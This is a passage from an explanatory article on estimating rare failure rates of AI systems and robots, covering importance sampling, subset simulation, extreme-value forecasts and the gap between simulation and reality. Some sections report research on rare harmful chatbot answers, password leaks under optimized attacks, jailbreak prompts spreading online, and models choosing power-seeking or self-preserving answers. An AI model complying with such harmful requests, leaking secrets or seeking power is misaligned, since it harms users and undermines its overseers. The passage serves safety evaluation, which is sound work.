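| A rate 20 percent below the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

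The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That figure assumes the test cars kill no one. The other two rows are more realistic because they allow for deaths, which cars that only match human drivers will sometimes cause. Smaller improvements take many more miles to prove. If driverless cars were only 5 percent safer than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of testing.

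Kalra and Paddock call their results optimistic, partly because they assume the death rate from human driving is known exactly and constant. That rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

The number of years, unlike the number of miles, depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. But putting 10,000 cars on public roads is already deployment, so the real crash data they produce would come too late to inform the decision to deploy. For injuries and minor crashes, Kalra and Paddock's figures show that testing before deployment can be practical, at least if the cars are much safer than human drivers.

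These arguments don't rule out extreme reliability, but it is difficult to establish in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention the switches in the American telephone network, which for years reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Engineers knew this from the operating records of very many switches. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard that defines SIL 4 highly recommends statistical testing at that level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

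### What the owner already knows

The assessor usually knows something about the robot before testing it. Its engineers have analysed how it can fail, and they may have proved that parts of its software are correct or run a similar model for years. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. The assessor gives each possible failure rate a prior probability before the test, then updates that probability according to how likely the results would be if that were the true rate.

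Littlewood and Strigini used this method to show how little confidence a failure-free test adds. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, modeled as treating all rates as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without a failure should expect a 50 percent chance of another t hours without one. To conclude after a thousand failure-free hours that a system had even odds of lasting a million, an assessor in one of their examples had to start with a 46 percent belief in that conclusion.

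The usual Bayesian method also requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can honestly state, though they may be able to say something much more limited. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 and has no further opinion. Of all the priors that fit such a statement, conservative Bayesian inference uses the one least favourable to the system.

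Suppose the owner wants to claim that the robot's rate of dangerous failures is at most b = 1/10,000. Before the test, the owner has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε = 1/100,000. After n trials without a dangerous failure, the probability of each possible rate f is proportional to its prior probability times (1 − f)ⁿ, the chance that a robot with that rate would get through all n trials without one.

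The least favourable prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, because among the rates up to ε this one predicts a clean record least well. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because among the rates that would make the claim false these predict a clean record best. The owner's confidence in the claim is therefore at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Setting this to 0.95 and replacing (1 − x)ⁿ with the close approximation e^(−nx) gives the number of clean trials:

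n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (b − ε)

| Prior confidence θ that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials for 95 percent confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

Good prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing required. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that for driverless cars, high prior confidence could bring the required mileage down to a feasible level. But when that confidence is 50 percent, the conservative method requires more trials than the 30,000 from the rule of three. The two methods also calculate different things. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a classical 95 percent bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, there would have been at most a 5 percent chance of a clean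 record. Only the Bayesian calculation gives a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, which is probably what most owners think they are getting.

The table also shows that the reduction in trials comes from the owner's prior belief. An owner who starts out 95 percent confident needs no trials, because the prior already contains the claim. The method therefore helps only if a belief like "80 percent" has a good basis, which Littlewood and Strigini doubt. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable products in ten attempts, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the probability that the next product will be ultra-reliable is 11/12, or 92 percent. Few methods have even that record. A mathematical proof also leaves room for doubt, because it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini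 think combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the strictest targets require.

Later work has extended the conservative method without removing this dependence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* adapts it to tests in which some failures occur, as they will on the road. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes versions that carry evidence from one software release to the next, provided the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. Other versions tie a staged release to the evidence as it accumulates.

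Littlewood and Strigini suggest instead designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be ultra-reliable. The warehouse could install a simple barrier that cuts the robot's power when somebody comes near. Suppose the robot makes a dangerous move in at most one job in 10,000, and the barrier fails to stop at most one such move in 100. If the two fail independently, injuries occur at most once in a million jobs. The owner can then test each part separately, with about 30,000 clean trials for the robot and 300 for the barrier, instead of three million for the whole system. (The combined confidence is somewhat below 95 percent, since either bound could be wrong.) This calculation again depends on independence. If a pile of boxes can hide a worker from both the robot's camera and the barrier's sensor, the owner can't simply multiply the two failure rates.

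### A million runs in the wrong simulator

Simulation can supply many trials quickly, but that may not solve the whole problem. If 1,000 simulated robots each finish a job every second, they complete three million jobs in 50 minutes. Butler and Finelli accepted in 1993 that fast tests could verify extreme reliability for slow systems. If a computer receives one input a day in use but can be tested on ten a second, showing that it meets their target would take 1.3 years instead of a million years. They doubted that many real-time systems could be tested so much faster than they run. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second in use, and checking whether each answer is right can take longer than producing it.

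Computers have become much faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their review of the debate after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that very long simulated tests are now feasible. They write that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available, and they reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. But they add that once trials are easy to run, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment behaves correctly and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted.

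The warehouse example shows why more trials cannot settle those doubts. The robot fails at 1 percent of simulated jobs and 3.35 percent of real ones, because the simulator handles soft bags badly and the test contains too few of them. The expected squared error of a forecast from n independent simulated trials, with f as the simulated failure rate, is:

(simulated rate − real rate)² + f(1 − f) / n

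More trials shrink only the second term. Here the first term is the square of 2.35 percentage points, and the second is smaller than that after 18 trials. A million simulated jobs would give a narrow 95 percent interval, about 0.98 to 1.02 percent, that excludes the real failure rate of 3.35 percent. A hundred real jobs with three failures would give a much wider interval, 0.6 to 8.5 percent, that includes it.

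The narrow interval from the million simulated jobs leaves out doubt about the simulator itself. An owner can account for that doubt by assigning it a probability, as Littlewood and Strigini recommended for modelling assumptions in general. Suppose the owner is 90 percent sure that the simulator and its scoring rule are accurate enough for the claim, and assumes the claim is false if they are not. If the trials would justify 95 percent confidence in the claim when both are accurate enough, the overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. An unlimited number of simulated trials without a failure would raise it only to 90 percent. To raise it further, the owner has to compare the simulator with the real robot.

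## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them to occur?

Most simulated trials reveal little about a rare failure because they don't include the conditions that cause it. Suppose the warehouse robot never drops a normal crate but drops one overloaded crate in ten, and one job in 1,000 involves an overloaded crate. It then drops one crate per 10,000 jobs. By the rule of three, checking a rate that low takes about 30,000 trials. About 30 of them would involve an overloaded crate, and the rest would show only that the robot can handle normal ones.

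Real systems are harder to test than this because testers have no list of the dangerous situations. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes events that are both rare and scattered through a space with very many variables, such as the position and speed of every nearby car.

### Importance sampling

If the owner knows that overloaded crates are the problem, the obvious remedy is to simulate more of them. The test mix then no longer matches the real one, so the share of failures in the test is far too high, but the owner can correct for that exactly. Statisticians call this importance sampling. They usually write P for the real mix and Q for the test mix, the other way round from the p and q in the warehouse equation. The tester draws n trials from Q, gives each failure the weight P(s)/Q(s) for its situation s, and averages over all the trials:

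Estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ P(s)/Q(s), summed over the failures

Here is the calculation for a test in which half of the crates are overloaded:

| Situation | Share of real jobs, P | Share of test jobs, Q | Weight, P/Q | Chance of a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded crate | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 10% |
| Normal crate | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 |

In 1,000 trials, the robot handles about 500 overloaded crates and drops 50 of them, a raw failure rate of 5 percent across all trials. Overloaded crates are 500 times more common in the test than in deployment, so each drop counts as 0.002 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14 percent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 trials to be as precise.

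The saving depends on Q including every situation in which the robot fails. Suppose the robot also drops 40 percent of wet crates, which make up one job in 2,000. That adds two drops per 10,000 jobs, so the true rate is three in 10,000. If the test never includes a wet crate, the estimate stays at one in 10,000 however many trials the owner runs, and the confidence interval shrinks around the wrong number. The estimate is mathematically guaranteed to be right on average only if Q(s) is above zero wherever real failures occur.

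A common safeguard is to draw some of the trials from the real mix of situations. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems, calls this a defensive mixture. This ensures that every real situation has some chance of appearing in the test and keeps the weights from becoming enormous.

A small test can still miss the wet crates. If 100 of the 1,000 trials come from the real mix, the robot will drop a wet crate in only about one test in 50. The other 49 tests will estimate the failure rate at about one in 10,000. In the remaining test, the single drop has a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate above 1 percent. The estimates are correct on average over many such tests, but almost every owner gets one that is about a third of the true rate.

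DNV's procedure first looks for the dangerous region. A statistical model of the system, updated after each trial, predicts where safe behavior ends and failure begins, and testers run the next trials where that prediction is most uncertain. They then sample heavily from the region it identifies and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a confidence level such as 99.9 percent. DNV tried this on simulations of a car's adaptive cruise control and of a drone that had to stay within a range of heights, and got tighter bounds than ordinary sampling did. DNV says the bound assumes that the simulator is accurate enough and that the probability distribution P describes real operating conditions.

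### Accelerated tests of driverless cars

The best-known use of importance sampling on an AI system is a simulation of road traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues started from recordings of real driving. Most of the simulated cars around the test vehicle behave as those drivers did, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply, with a probability learned by a neural network. When a crash follows, its weight is the probability of that sequence of moves in natural traffic divided by the probability of the same sequence in the test.

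The network was hard to train because almost none of the data from ordinary driving is relevant to crashes. In one experiment, the network learned nothing from the full data. When Feng and colleagues discarded 99.3 percent of the time steps, keeping only those in which a crash was a real possibility, it learned to provoke crashes.

In their basic test, a simulated car drove 400 meters along a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32 percent of trials with the trained traffic and in about 16 out of 100 million trials with natural traffic, so each crash with the trained traffic counted, on average, as roughly one 20,000th of a crash. After this weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the tests. Reaching a set precision took 190 million trials with natural traffic and 91,000 with the trained traffic. For a second driving system, which the network had not encountered in training,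 the trained traffic took about 1,000 times fewer trials than natural traffic would have. The researchers also tested the method on two test tracks with a real car that reacted to virtual vehicles.

In one version of the training, the crash rate in the tests rose as training continued, which looked like success, but the weighted estimate was too low. Feng and colleagues could see this because they had also run more than 200 million trials in natural traffic. Testers who use importance sampling to avoid running that many trials would have nothing to compare their estimate with.

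The estimate also depends on how well the simulated traffic matches real traffic, since that determines P. Some evidence suggests the match can be close. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometers in a simulated roundabout, against 1.21 at the real one. The types and severity of the crashes also matched police records. This was a single roundabout, though, and its crash record comes from traffic between 2016 and 2020. Other drivers may behave differently around a car with no one at the wheel.

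Some of the same researchers have since combined the method with a more conventional driving test. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) first put a car through 14 known scenarios at several levels of difficulty, then estimated its crash rate in accelerated traffic. They tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed six or eight of the scenarios (the paper gives both figures) and had an estimated crash rate of about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of a human driver. The accelerated test also showed that the car sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts, a failure the scenarios had not covered and the developers then fixed.

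At one crash every 330 miles, ordinary simulation would have exposed the problem within a few thousand miles. Importance sampling is most valuable for a car that is already about as safe as a human driver, and Autoware's result doesn't show how well the method works for such a car.

Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 90 percent of driverless-car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. This is partly because so much driving is uneventful, but it is still a reason to keep sampling ordinary situations. Testers who focus on what looks dangerous to them may miss situations the car handles badly.

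### Learning where a language model fails

It is often hard to guess which inputs will make a language model fail. Kim and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b failed mainly when two sevenths of a juggler's golf balls were blue, a pattern a tester would be unlikely to guess. They show how to find such patterns automatically and then use them for importance sampling.

Besides gpt-oss-20b, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (an Alibaba model) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on nine arithmetic problems in which the names and numbers could be varied. Each model answered a question several times, and only its most common answer counted.

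In the highlighted cases, 81 to 86 percent of the failures occurred at a single parameter value. On a problem about sugar and water, the Qwen model made 86 percent of its errors when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water, because it then applied an unnecessary conversion between cups and teaspoons. On another problem, Gemini made 81 percent of its errors when one area was 35, and it often miscalculated 35 × 43.

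Kim and colleagues find these values with the cross-entropy method, which builds the test mix Q in rounds:

1. Draw each parameter value with equal probability, and run the model on the resulting questions.
2. Look only at the failures, weighted by P/Q, and calculate how often each value appears among them.
3. Move Q a tenth of the way toward those frequencies, and draw the next questions from the new Q.
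4. After ten rounds, mix Q with the original distribution as a safeguard, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

For example, if a value appears in 10 percent of the questions and 82 percent of the failures, its share of the test rises to 17 percent after one round and 57 percent after ten.

Most of the savings exceeded a factor of two, and the largest was a factor of 156, for Gemini on a single problem with 16 answers per question. With four answers per question, the method saved almost nothing on the same problem, because random slips still accounted for many of the failures and no choice of Q can target those. The method also saved hardly anything on a problem that Gemini got wrong 2.6 percent of the time, because the failures were spread over many values.

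The results show that models with similar benchmark scores can fail at substantially different rates. On a problem about fish, all three models were more than 99.9 percent accurate, but gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254 percent of the questions and Qwen on 0.0614 percent, or 2.4 times as often. A test with 1,000 questions would usually have found no errors in either model.

These are failure rates for a majority vote, so they leave out many errors that a user who asked only once would encounter. They also cover only small models and narrow families of questions. The method updates Q only when a round produces at least one failure. Kim and colleagues excluded cases with too few failures from the main comparison, and where they saw none in a million trials, they could report only an upper bound of 0.00053 percent, which comes from counting clean trials, as the rule of three does. Most of the rates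 the paper measures precisely are in the range of three or four nines, not the five in its title.

### Subset simulation

A tester who sees no failures may still see near misses. Suppose the simulator records how far each crate slips in the robot's gripper, and the robot drops the crate once it has slipped ten centimeters. The tester runs 1,000 random jobs and finds that the crate slips more than one centimeter in the worst 100. The tester then makes small random changes to those 100 jobs, such as a slightly heavier load or a different grip, and keeps only the changes that still give more than a centimeter of slip, until there are again 1,000 jobs. In the worst 100 of these, the crate slips more than three centimeters, and after another round, more than six. In the next round, the robot drops 100 of the 1,000 crates.

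This is subset simulation, which writes a tiny probability as a product of larger conditional ones:

P(drop) = P(slip > 1) × P(slip > 3, given > 1) × P(slip > 6, given > 3) × P(drop, given > 6)

The four factors are each 0.1, so the estimated probability of a drop is one in 10,000. The first round runs 1,000 jobs, and each of the other three reuses 100 old jobs and runs 900 new ones, for a total of 3,700 trials. The same number of ordinary trials would probably have produced no drops. The calculation works only if the random changes preserve the real mix of jobs, so that among jobs with a given amount of slip, unusual loads are as rare as they are in the warehouse.

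*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to chatbots with a system called RareTrap. One behavior it measures is an extremely long response, which wastes computing power. Response length, like the slipping of the crate, shows how close a trial is to failure. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, a tenth of the prompts produced more than 878 tokens (word fragments). A tenth of the next set exceeded 1,719, and a tenth of the set after that exceeded 8,118. Of the last set, 33.5 percent reached the target of 20,000. Multiplying the four fractions gives an estimated rate of 0.0335 percent, or about one prompt in 3,000, from 3,700 trials.

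The test covered ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all twelve produced the behavior. In four configurations, Eshra and colleagues also estimated the probability by ordinary sampling, and the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the sampling estimate's 95 percent confidence interval each time. They do not claim to have validated the method for much rarer events, where this check would require too many samples. They point out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates rates from conversations like those in real use, also loses precision for very rare behavior.

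The main problem with the results is the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues needed a distribution they could calculate with, so they turned random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second, usually small, language model. Real users do not write that way, and the results depend heavily on which second model is used. For one Nvidia model, the probability of a very long response was 54.5 percent with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93 percent with prompts built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures do not estimate how common the behavior is in deployment. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts. In one such comparison, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.1 percent to 100 percent across models.

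Subset simulation also needs near misses that lead up to the failure. If a software crash opens the gripper, the crate falls without slipping first, so a search that selects jobs by how much the crate slips won't favor the jobs where this happens.

### Extreme-value forecasts

Importance sampling and subset simulation both deliberately make a system fail many times. This is harmless when the environment is simulated, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately provoking severe failures in an AI system may be dangerous even during an evaluation. The alternative is to extrapolate from a test with no failures.

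In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of rare harmful answers. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 can still comply once. They call the chance that a given query produces the harmful behavior the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by asking the same question many times. For a specific harmful sentence, they can also calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, even if the model never writes the sentence during testing.

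The forecast concerns the worst query in a large deployment. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample does. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

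log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a line, with parameters a and b, to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it. Setting the share of queries above a given score to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed, which is roughly the score of the worst of n queries.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction. Say the worst query in 100 has one chance in a million of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has one chance in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a reduction of one third, and the forecast assumes it will keep falling by a third:

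| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Evaluation |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Evaluation |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts from a few hundred queries and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings for this test, 72 percent were that accurate, and the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the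 scores.

They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions, and the total risk from many queries that are each unlikely to cause harm. That total can be high. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

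A forecast that is off by a factor of ten may still be good enough for a developer who wants to know whether a behavior will appear hourly or once a year. The forecasts' limited range is a more serious problem. They covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, such as 100,000 queries from a test of 100, while popular chatbots handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could be extended that far, but checking this would have been too expensive. They also assumed that the evaluation queries came from the same distribution as the deployment queries.

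Schwarzer and Niekum divided the error in such forecasts into three parts. The first comes from chance variation in which inputs score highest, and it tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The second arises if the true relationship bends away from the fitted line, which can make the forecast wrong in either direction. The third comes from a rare kind of input that is missing from the evaluation, and it makes the forecast too low.

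As an example of the last problem, they imagine that one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation with a million prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about 100. If the evaluation contains none, its highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line through them describes only ordinary prompts. This can happen even if both sets are fair samples from the same distribution.

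Their forecasts were also too low on real prompts. Using messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

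If a model's behavior on common inputs carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, a better formula cannot help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst scores lie on the line used to forecast them. In a game where a chatbot has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. The training needs a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. Without one, the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent.

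The method has so far worked on models with up to eight billion parameters. It also requires training data that contains the rare kind of input, and developers cannot include attacks they have never thought of. In the password game, 0.32 percent of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts would usually miss these, but the training data included them.

### Finding failures and counting them

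Finding kinds of failure that nobody has thought of therefore requires red teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail. Red teaming can find a failure in an afternoon that random sampling would not produce in a million trials, but it doesn't measure how common the failure is. A red team that gets 40 harmful answers in 200 attempts has a 20 percent success rate at attacking the system. This is not an estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the team chose prompts that seemed likely to work and changed them when they didn't. Nobody knows the distribution Q that the prompts were drawn from, so the results can't be weighted to correct for how they were chosen.

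Jones and colleagues describe how an optimizer searching for failures may find one so rare that it would never come up in practice, or may look in the wrong place and miss one that comes up every day. Finding no failures is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, and finding one is weak evidence that the system will fail often.

One example of a failure may be enough for a developer to fix it, but an owner deciding whether to deploy also needs to know how often it will happen. Once a tester has discovered that the robot drops wet crates, the owner can estimate the rate by making wet crates 20 percent of the next 1,000 trials. The robot will drop about 80 of those 200 crates. If wet crates make up 0.0005 of real jobs, each drop gets a weight of 0.0005/0.2 = 0.0025. Adding the weights and dividing by the 1,000 trials gives 0.0002, the missing two drops per 10,000 jobs. The share of real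 jobs with wet crates has to come from the warehouse's own records, because the simulator can only be used to measure how often the robot drops them.

Even good records may not help if people deliberately choose inputs to cause a failure. A prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards may be one in a billion among ordinary conversations, but once somebody posts it online, thousands of people can send it the same day. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, but the forecasts do not cover this. The risk of this kind of failure depends more on how easily an attacker can find the prompt than on how often an ordinary user would type it by accident.

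## How well does a simulator predict a physical robot's success rate?

Importance sampling and the other methods above estimate how often a robot fails in a simulator. The owner also needs to know how much that rate differs from its real failure rate in the same situations. With the soft bags, for example, the warehouse robot failed 3 percent of the time in simulation and 10 percent in reality.

### Where the error comes from

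Contact between objects is especially hard to simulate. When a real gripper closes on a bag, the material deforms and the surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators usually use approximations that take less computation, such as contact at single points or a spring between the two surfaces. A bag that stays in the simulated gripper may therefore slide out of the real one.

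Even a good contact model needs accurate values for friction and mass distribution. These are hard to measure, and they change as parts wear out or warm up.

Simulated sensor data is usually cleaner than real data. Many simulated cameras leave out lens flare and the distortion caused by camera movement. Simulated depth sensors often have random errors of a constant size, whereas a real sensor's errors depend on the distance and the surface. A robot that learned to recognize objects rendered with simple lighting and generic textures may not recognize them in a real room.

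Most simulators assume that a motor produces the requested force immediately. Real motors lag, their gears have some play, and a battery's voltage drops during fast movements, which leaves less force available. The electronics and the communication link add more delay. These differences matter less when a robot moves slowly, so engineers sometimes limit its speed when they first deploy it.

### Reducing the error

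In system identification, engineers measure the real robot's behavior and adjust the simulator to match it. They can tune physical quantities such as friction, as well as delays and the controller's command rate.

One way to check the result is to record the commands a real robot received, replay them in the simulator and compare the movements. With s(t) for the state of the robot and its surroundings at time step t, and T for the number of steps, the replay error is:

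Replay error = (1/T) × Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²

A large replay error is a strong sign that the simulator is wrong, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the predicted success rate is wrong. During a replay, the robot can't react to what happens. A robot that can detect a bag slipping and tighten its grip might succeed both in simulation and in reality, even though the replayed movements diverge.

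Tuning a simulator's parameters cannot add physics that its equations leave out. If a simulator treats a bag as a rigid block, no friction value will make the bag sag. Engineers can instead train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real movements, and use the network to correct the simulator. Researchers have done this for the air forces on a fast drone and for a soft, air-powered robot arm.

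Domain randomization makes the robot more tolerant of the simulator's errors without correcting them. Developers train the robot in many versions of the simulator, with different masses, friction, delays, textures and lighting. A robot that learns to succeed in all of them has a good chance of succeeding in a real environment within the range they cover. The method has helped train walking robots and a drone that raced at champion level. But varying the friction of a simulated rigid block doesn't prepare a robot to handle a bag that sags.

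An owner can also test a finished robot in simulation while randomly varying settings such as friction. Suppose the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time at the estimated friction but only 90 percent when friction is slightly lower. The 99 percent then depends on a measurement that could easily be slightly wrong. If the success rate barely changes, the owner can worry less about friction, but the test still doesn't cover effects that every version of the simulator omits.

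### Ranking robots and predicting their success rates

Researchers usually judge a simulator by running several control policies in it and on a real robot, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of success rates. If policy *i* has a real success rate xᵢ and a simulated success rate yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the Pearson correlation is:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

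A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a straight line, which can be any line that rises. If three robots succeed 97, 98 and 99 percent of the time in simulation and 40, 50 and 60 percent in reality, the correlation is 1. A developer could use the simulation results to pick the best of the three, but that robot would fail at 40 percent of its real jobs instead of the predicted 1 percent.

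Another common measure, the mean maximum rank violation, penalizes only errors in the simulator's ranking of policies. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all the policies. The three robots above get a perfect score of 0 here too.

Much of the evidence in favor of simulators concerns rankings. A well-known example comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments released in 2024. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, its developers used system identification and edited images to make the simulation more realistic. They found that it ranked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, in the same order as real tests did. *GigaWorld-1*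 (2026) lists rankings, success rates and risk profiles as separate things a simulator should reproduce, but uses correlation as a key measure of a simulator's quality.

### One simulator, errors in both directions

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the difference between ranking and prediction. Its system turns a video of a real scene into a simulation by reconstructing each object's shape and using a vision-language model to estimate the object's mass and friction. The researchers compared simulated and real success rates for up to five policies on each of seven tabletop tasks. The average correlation was 0.911 and the average rank violation was 0.018, both very good.

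In one task, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate and then a cup in the bowl:

| Policy | Simulated success rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 64% | 100% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0% | 40% |

The correlation is 0.88 and the rank violation is 0, but anyone who took the simulated rates literally would have rejected π0, which succeeded in all 25 real trials. With so few trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent. The correlation is also weak evidence because it covers only three policies. If the simulated and real rates were unrelated and followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.88 or more would still occur about one time in six.

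On other tasks, the simulated rate was too high. GR00T N1.7 cleared the table in 28 percent of simulated trials and 8 percent of real ones. For putting a marker in a cup, the simulated rates were within eight percentage points of the real ones for all five policies. A simulator that is accurate for one task may therefore be inaccurate for another, even on the same robot.

The direction of the error also depends on where the policy learned the task. Ranawaka and colleagues trained π0.5 to put a marker in a drawer, using either real or simulated demonstrations. The version trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 20 percent of simulated trials and 60 percent of real ones. The figures were reversed for the version trained on simulated demonstrations, so no single correction to the simulator's success rate could be right for both.

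This is a serious problem for a developer who trains a robot in a simulator and then tests it there. Ranawaka and colleagues trained 12 policies this way for a robot with two arms. Seven of them succeeded in at least 97 percent of simulated trials:

| Task | Simulated success rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Throw away trash | 97% | 0% |
| Throw away trash | 98% | 9% |
| Throw away trash | 97% | 28% |
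| Throw away trash | 98% | 45% |
| Stack dishes | 100% | 37% |
| Put a pot on a stove | 100% | 99% |
| Put a pot on a stove | 100% | 100% |

Simulation didn't rank the trash policies usefully either. The policies, which were trained on different numbers of object variants, scored within one point of each other in simulation but 45 points apart in reality. Part of the gap between simulation and reality may come from how the researchers selected the policies. They saved several versions of each during training and kept the one with the best simulated score, which favors versions that happen to suit the simulator.

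Seven policies from one laboratory are too few to give a general probability that a robot with a near-perfect simulated score will work. An owner needs that probability, and Yang and colleagues propose reporting it as the chance that the real success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, given the simulated rate. They list this separately from the size of the difference between the two rates, and leave the measurement to future experiments.

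Simulated success rates can correlate better with real ones without becoming more accurate. Ranawaka and colleagues raised the average correlation on three difficult tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated trials with part of the task already done, which made the simulated tasks easier than the real ones. On the marker task, the simulated rates for all three policies were too low before the change and too high after it.

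The researchers also tested the policies in PolaRiS, an earlier system that rebuilds real scenes. There, π0 never stacked the dishes and π0.5 succeeded 8 percent of the time. For putting a cup in a bowl, the correlation was −0.40, so policies that did better in reality tended to do worse in simulation. This comparison puts PolaRiS at a disadvantage because Ranawaka and colleagues skipped a step its developers recommend, which is to train a policy briefly on PolaRiS's simulated data before the test. A version of π0.5 with such training did better, but the owner then tests a slightly different policy from the one that will control the real robot.

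### Correcting the simulated rate with real trials

If an owner can afford some real trials, they can measure the simulator's error and subtract it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents a method called SureSim, which applies a statistical technique known as prediction-powered inference. The owner runs n real trials and repeats each in the simulator with the same object and starting position, then runs N further simulated trials. Let Y be 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure, and let f be the same for a simulated trial. The estimated real success rate is:

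(1/N) × Σ f, over the extra simulations + (1/n) × Σ (Y − f), over the pairs

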